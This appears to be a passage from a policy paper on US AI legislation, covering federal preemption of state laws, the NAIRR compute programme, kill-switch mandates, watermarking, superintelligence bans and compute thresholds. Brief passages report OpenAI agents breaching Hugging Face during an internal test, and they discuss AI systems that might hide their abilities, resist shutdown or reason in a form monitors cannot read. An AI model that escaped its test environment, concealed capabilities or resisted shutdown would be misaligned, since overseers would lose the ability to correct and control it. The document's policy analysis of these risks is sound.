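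The result also depends on whether the comparison covers whole laws or individual provisions. California's SB 53 gives developers more time to report incidents than the FRONTIER Act does, but it has a broader ban on false statements and includes whistleblower protections that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Comparing whole laws would require a judge to weigh a 12-day delay in reporting against protection from being fired. Comparing individual provisions is easier and would displace only California's deadline, but developers would face the strictest version of every rule.

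Federal law offers several models for the decision:

- **Courts, with a definition.** The federal health privacy rule lists what makes a state law "more stringent", such as giving patients greater access to their records, and judges settle disputes.
- **An agency, on request.** A 1999 financial privacy law lets anyone ask the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau whether a state law gives greater protection.
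- **The state, with federal review.** California may set its own car-emission standards if it finds them at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate". It needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency, which must grant one unless it finds specific faults.

Federal approval can disappear for political reasons. In 2025 Congress revoked several of California's emission waivers, although the state argued that the law Congress used did not apply to waivers. An Under Secretary of Commerce who answered to a president opposed to state AI laws might find few of them more protective. Courts are slower but safer, particularly if the statute defines the test:

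> A State requirement is at least as protective if it covers all the developers, models and events that the corresponding requirement of this Act covers, and its deadlines are at least as short. It remains in force until a court holds otherwise.

The 24-hour rule that covers only injuries would fail this test, even though it gives officials something the federal rule doesn't. Dropping the comparison is safer, since a state's 15-day deadline does no harm to a developer that must already report to the federal government within 72 hours. Congress could instead let every state requirement stand unless a company cannot obey both laws, which is close to what Alan Butler of EPIC proposes. It could avoid duplicate paperwork by letting companies meet the state requirement with a copy of their federal report. SB 53 already allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a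 federal incident-reporting rule that is equivalent or stricter.

Any floor would still leave states free to take steps Congress might not expect, such as banning models above a certain size. The Constitution would give companies limited protection against such laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers raise the pigs whose meat is sold there, although most of the farms were in other states. If Congress wants to let states require more disclosure than federal law does but prevent them from imposing stricter bans, it has to write both rules into the statute.

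### Attempts to preempt without a statute

The administration has tried to displace state AI laws without waiting for Congress, mainly through its December 2025 order on a national policy framework for AI. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argues that preemption will require a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of government involved.

The order's Justice Department task force can sue states, but only on existing legal grounds. The order suggests that some state laws interfere with interstate commerce, an argument that *Ross* weakened considerably. It also suggests that existing federal regulations override some state laws, but few federal AI regulations exist for a state law to conflict with.

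The order's funding condition covers the non-deployment funds of the federal broadband programme BEAD, which are what states have left after paying to build networks. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), Congress may attach conditions to grants if they are clear and related to the programme's purpose. A president generally may not add conditions that Congress did not authorise, as the Ninth Circuit held in 2018 when the first Trump administration tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their help with immigration enforcement. States would also have unusually good evidence that Congress did not authorise this condition, because Congress had considered such a condition and turned it down. The moratorium that the Senate rejected would have taken funding from states that enforced AI rules, according to Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*.

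The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement relies on federal law implicitly overriding state AI laws that conflict with it. This is ordinary conflict preemption, so the dispute is about whether the commission has any rules for a state law to conflict with. A policy statement is not such a rule because it does not bind companies. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, in the introduction to a rule, that its labelling decisions overrode state injury suits. To override state AI laws, the commission would need to issue a binding regulation within the powers Congress has given it.

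Informal pressure has had quicker results. No federal law overrode Utah's HB 286, but it died in the state Senate after a White House letter of 12 February 2026 called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so he will bring the bill back from the Senate.

Neither the task force nor the commission's theory had produced a court ruling by late November 2026, and Colorado changed its act before a judge could decide the suits from the Justice Department and xAI. xAI's separate suit against AB 2013 rests on free speech and trade secrets, not preemption. But an older federal statute has overridden at least one state AI law. In August 2025, a federal judge in the *Kohls v. Bonta* litigation held that Section 230 preempts AB 2655, a California law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive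 AI-made election material. Section 230 shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

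## Funding shared compute and leaving model design open

Congress can also pay for computing power that universities and small firms share. The June draft would have written a national research computing programme into law alongside its preemption clause, according to Roll Call (2026). The combination makes political sense because members who dislike telling companies how to build models can still vote to let more people study and build them.

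### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers time on supercomputers, cloud credits, datasets and access to AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a two-year pilot in January 2024. Fourteen other federal agencies and 28 private partners took part, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

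The private partners mostly contribute in kind. At the launch, for example, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and support, Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model access for research on safety and related subjects.

Researchers apply with a short proposal describing the project and the resources it needs. Successful applicants get machine time or credits instead of cash. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) notes that allocations run on a monthly cycle, so applicants don't have to wait for a yearly grant competition.

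*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. The National Science Foundation's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* cites more than 800 projects as proof of demand. But it does not report the total computing that researchers requested or received, so it is hard to tell how far supply falls short. Congress could require the programme to publish both totals every year.

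The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. On 1 September NSF moved to make it permanent, awarding $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The money pays for a single portal, user support, training and coordination. Federal agencies, NSF's other programmes and private partners still have to provide the computing.

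The National Science Foundation's (NSF) budget is uncertain. Its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asks for $3.96 billion in ordinary annual funding, including $655 million for AI research, education and infrastructure. Congress gave the agency $8.75 billion for 2026, and the House bill for 2027 would provide $7 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). Existing awards aren't secure either. In 2025 NSF cancelled many grants that officials considered too focused on diversity, including some on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026).

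### The CREATE AI Act

The CREATE AI Act, H.R. 2385, is the House bill that would put the NAIRR into law. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June 2026. Saxena's September article says that the 11 bills from the June draft cleared the committee in July but doesn't name them. H.R. 2385 is probably one of them, since it does what the draft proposed for the NAIRR, although its sponsors introduced it in 2025, before the draft existed. The committee approved an earlier version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it never became law.

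The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would direct NSF to establish the NAIRR if its director decides that the pilot succeeded. A Senate bill, S. 4441, would instead give NSF a year to set it up, according to the bill-tracking site CongressDocket.

Under the House text, NSF could charge fees but would have to offer a free tier. These groups could use the resource:

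- researchers, teachers and students at American universities and nonprofits;
- staff of federal agencies and federally funded research centres who need it for their work;
- people at small businesses that have received federal funding.

The funding condition excludes many of the firms that the bill's supporters want to help. A five-person start-up with a federal small-business grant would qualify, but an identical one funded by private investors would not. NSF and the White House science office could later add privately funded start-ups as an eligible category. Congress could also drop the condition and rely on the fee schedule to keep businesses from crowding out research.

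The House text also provides no money. An authorising law creates a programme, but Congress has to fund it separately each year. Such laws often name a target sum, but the House text doesn't. At the same session, Obernolte offered an amendment to the CAISI bill that would have raised the centre's authorised funding to $100 million, then withdrew it. The unanimous votes therefore came before anyone had to defend what the programmes would cost.

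### State programmes

Two states have their own plans for public computing, including California, whose SB 53 created a consortium to design a public cloud cluster called CalCompute. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, and the provision depends on funding from the legislature.

New York is further ahead. Governor Kathy Hochul announced Empire AI in January 2024 with more than $400 million in planned funding, including up to $275 million from the state. Its members, including the state's public universities, Columbia, Cornell and New York University, already share a working computing centre at the University at Buffalo.

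State programmes are less exposed to federal budget cuts, but they mostly serve their own state's institutions, so a researcher in Wyoming cannot use Empire AI. NSF plans to support state and regional computing hubs that would work with the NAIRR. None of the preemption clauses proposed in 2026 would threaten these programmes, because buying computers imposes no obligation on AI developers.

### How much computing the money buys

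A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 79 million chip-hours if each AI chip performs 10^15 operations a second at 35% utilisation, as in the earlier training example. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $159 million.

The table compares that run with three annual budgets, assuming all the money goes on chips. The first is one year of NSF's $35 million award. The second is hypothetical. The third is based on a federal task force's January 2023 recommendation to spend $2.6 billion on the NAIRR over six years. The fourth column counts projects that each use eight chips for six months.

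| Annual budget | Chip-hours | Share of one 10^26 run | Projects supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | 3.5 million | 4% | 100 |
| $50 million | 25 million | 31% | 710 |
| $433 million | 217 million | 273% | 6,200 |

Private spending is far larger. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). The task force's annual budget is 0.06% of that.

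### Objections to public compute

These sums are too small for universities to compete with OpenAI at training frontier models. Even the largest budget in the table would pay for fewer than three such training runs a year. But most outside research doesn't require training a frontier model. A team can download an open-weight model and study whether fine-tuning removes its safeguards, or how the model represents dangerous knowledge. Testing a finished model can also be cheap. In the British hacking test, the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a dozen attempts at a task of that size would cost roughly $2,000.

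Another objection is that the programme subsidises chip and cloud companies. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for large technology companies, among the bill's endorsers. Public money spent on cloud credits does go to such companies, but the amounts are tiny relative to their revenue. Support also extends well beyond industry. MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* notes that ARI, which wants some of the strictest rules on developers, endorsed the bill.

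Dependence on donors is a bigger worry. Researchers who learn on one company's tools tend to keep using them, and a team that relies on OpenAI's credits may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings about OpenAI. The committee adopted an amendment requiring the NAIRR's resources to work together, which should make it easier to switch suppliers. NSF could also keep donors out of decisions about which projects receive their credits.

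The objection that shared compute has little to do with safety is partly right. The House text gives the NAIRR three purposes, which are to advance AI research, train workers and expand research capacity. A project on crop disease would fit them as well as one on loss of control. Bruch lists interpretability, security and trust among the programme's goals, but nothing in the House text reserves any computing for them. Congress could add a share:

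> At least 20 percent of the computing that the NAIRR allocates each year shall support research on the safety, security and independent evaluation of AI models.

With the hypothetical $50 million budget, that share would support about 140 projects a year. Some of the researchers on those projects might later work for the licensed verifiers that the FRONTIER Act depends on, which barely exist now. As a nonprofit, METR would presumably also qualify for the resource, which could reduce its reliance on free credits from companies.

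Computing alone would not let outsiders check a developer's claims, because the most important models are behind company interfaces or still unreleased. The House text counts models among the NAIRR's resources but relies on voluntary contributions. A developer could therefore decline to contribute, or withdraw access after an embarrassing result. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers access by law, and Congress could extend a narrower right to academic researchers:

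> A large frontier developer shall give researchers whom the National Science Foundation selects access to each deployed frontier model for safety research, and may not end that access because of their findings.

The compute programme doesn't have to be in the same statute as the preemption clause. Its bill has passed committee unanimously, while the FRONTIER Act has yet to get a hearing, so combining them could delay the compute programme. But universities and small firms in every state would gain from the programme, so including it might win votes for a package that also limits state power.

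### Regulating risk without prescribing design

The FRONTIER Act largely leaves model design to developers, much as a law that sets a maximum stopping distance for cars leaves the choice of brakes to the manufacturer. Its duties concern safety frameworks, reports, audits and the level of catastrophic risk, and the bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office prescribes no model architecture, training method or dataset.

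Verifiers may recommend particular safeguards, and an emergency order may require a developer to add specified safeguards to keep a model in use. Both address a risk found in a particular model, so they don't impose one design on the whole industry.

A design-neutral law is less likely to become outdated, and it is harder for an established company to lobby for rules that favour its own methods. Neutrality is a drawback when one design is much easier to supervise than another. Many safety researchers want models to keep reasoning in text that people can read, because the text can reveal a plan to cheat or deceive. Under a strictly neutral law, a developer could switch to a faster model that reasons only in unreadable numbers. Congress could address this without banning that design by requiring developers to show that they have a reliable way to monitor a model before they use it.

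Several proposals from 2026 go further into how companies build or run their models.

### Required kill switches

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring gradual measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

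The bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The model must have used more than $100 million of computing at market prices. At $2 a chip-hour, $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 operations, so the bill could apply to the efficient developer that the FRONTIER Act misses. Falling chip prices would raise the number of operations needed to qualify, although the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year.

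The best argument for the mandate is that a company has to build a shutdown system before it needs one. An emergency order is of little use if the developer can't find every running copy of its model, or if shutting it down would also take hospitals offline. Some companies have prepared, such as OpenAI with its 35-second halt system, but the law can't rely on all of them to do so. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers cite OpenAI's July incident as evidence against relying on voluntary commitments. Rep. Ted Lieu has argued that closed-weight models are already hacking other companies, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

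The mandate interferes little with model design, because most of the work it requires is in the software and data centres around the model. Its drafting has three problems.

The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during an internal test, might not count as a "covered incident" because the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so that exclusion arguably ends when the agents escape, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could specify that the exclusion stops applying once a system acts outside its test environment.

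Second, the Secretary would have to issue the binding rule within 90 days and voluntary standards on how to shut models down within 180 days, so companies could have to comply with the rule three months before the standards appeared.

Third, the bill fits open-weight models badly. A company that only published a model's weights would have no duties, but one that also hosted the model would have to be able to "shut down such technology", which is impossible for copies that other people have downloaded. Read literally, this requirement could prevent large hosting companies from publishing weights at all. Limiting the duty to copies that the company runs or controls would avoid an accidental ban.

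### Watermarking

Watermarking rules require AI companies to mark what their models produce. An image generator can add a pixel pattern that people can't see but software can detect. Before picking each word, a text generator can use the preceding words to divide its vocabulary into two halves, then slightly favour one half. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would come from the favoured halves, give or take 7. A passage with 140 almost certainly carries the watermark.

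A mandate to mark AI output makes sense because, when marking is voluntary, people who want to deceive others can use a product that doesn't do it. The mandate still affects how a product works, and it suits hosted models better because anyone who runs an open-weight text model can usually remove the watermarking step, which favours certain words. California's SB 942 covers images, audio and video but not text. Under it, companies that license their systems must contractually require licensees to keep the marking capability, which is hard to reconcile with open-weight licences that let users change anything.

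The House Science Committee has taken a softer approach. It voted 35 to 0 to approve H.R. 8893, which would have NIST support research and standards for showing where digital content came from. A member proposed adding a pilot programme on standards for disclosing this to users, then withdrew the proposal. Such standards leave companies free to choose a method, and Congress could later require a result, such as a minimum detection rate, without naming the technique.

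### Bans on superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI, and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which presumably means forced dissolution.

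Other proposals would restrict recursive self-improvement. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of it until federal safeguards exist, and that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban it along with superintelligence.

The strongest case for a ban starts from the possibility that no safeguard works. Disclosure, testing and shutdown orders all assume that people can still correct a system after finding a problem. If a system could hide its abilities and resist being turned off, people might be unable to correct it after the first serious failure. Companies that see this danger may keep developing such systems because they expect rivals to do so, and a law that binds every American developer removes part of that pressure. The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements, which would have to cover developers in other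 countries.

Supporters can point out that existing law already bans some activities outright, such as private development of biological weapons, because no level of care makes them acceptable. A cost-benefit test like the FRONTIER Act's would allow a very dangerous model if its expected benefits were large enough.

The hardest part of writing such a ban is defining superintelligence. The summary defines it partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Leading models already outperform most people at many kinds of programming, mathematics and written exams, so a prosecutor could argue that products now on sale are illegal. Crowell & Moring describe the bill as using narrower signs, including the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The last two are closer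 to the danger, but the ability to speed up AI research could cover ordinary coding assistants.

A ban on self-improvement has a similar problem, because it would regulate how companies work. Suppose AI writes 90% of a developer's code while people choose the experiments and decide what to train. A year later, AI also chooses most of the experiments. A statute would have to identify the point at which the company broke the law, and there is no agreed measure for that. Trahan's November outline would require disclosure and audits of self-improvement, which avoids having to define that point but wouldn't stop a company from passing it. Congress could start with the audits and authorise an agency to set a limit once it can measure self-improvement, though supporters of a ban would reply that the measurement might come too late.

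### Whether a compute threshold is neutral

In practice, a compute threshold favours developers who get more from less training or who rely on computing at run time, even though it counts operations the same way for every kind of model.

A system's design can also determine whether the law covers it. Suppose a company trains eight specialist models with 5 × 10^25 operations each and adds a small program that sends each question to the right one. The total is 4 × 10^26 operations, but no single model exceeds the threshold. A rival that used the same compute to train one general model would be covered. The FRONTIER Act could cover both by adding up the training compute of models that a developer offers as a single system.

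The bill counts "integer or floating-point operations" and gives each the same weight, whatever its precision. Some experimental analogue chips multiply numbers by combining electrical currents, and it isn't clear that they perform countable operations. Instructing the Under Secretary to set conversion rules would cover both differences in precision and analogue chips.

Public research could also cross the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, unlike New York's law, does not exempt universities. If the NAIRR spent most of a $433 million budget on one large open model, the university that trained it would become a frontier developer. Its AI spending would be well under $1 billion, so it would probably stay in the lowest tier and have to file only model and incident reports. Those duties seem reasonable for a model of that size, whoever built it.

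Open-weight models face the same threshold, but some of the resulting duties affect them differently. The bill's security provision concerns how a developer protects "nonpublic" weights, so publishing weights on purpose isn't a security failure. Releasing the weights of a model already on sale can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report. This requirement is sensible because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

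A model might pass verification as a hosted service but fail if its developer publishes the weights. Suppose the hosted version has a filter that blocks 99% of requests for help with a pathogen. Users who download the weights can run the model without the filter, so a verifier has to assess the danger without it. The verifier would also have to count the benefits of openness, such as letting universities study the model, but the bill gives no method for doing so.

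Emergency orders also lose most of their force once a model's weights are published, because they bind only the developer and those connected with it. They would probably not bind a university or a criminal group running its own copy. The government's best chance to prevent harm from open-weight models is therefore before release, so a drafter who wants to keep open release legal should require the most demanding tests at that stage.
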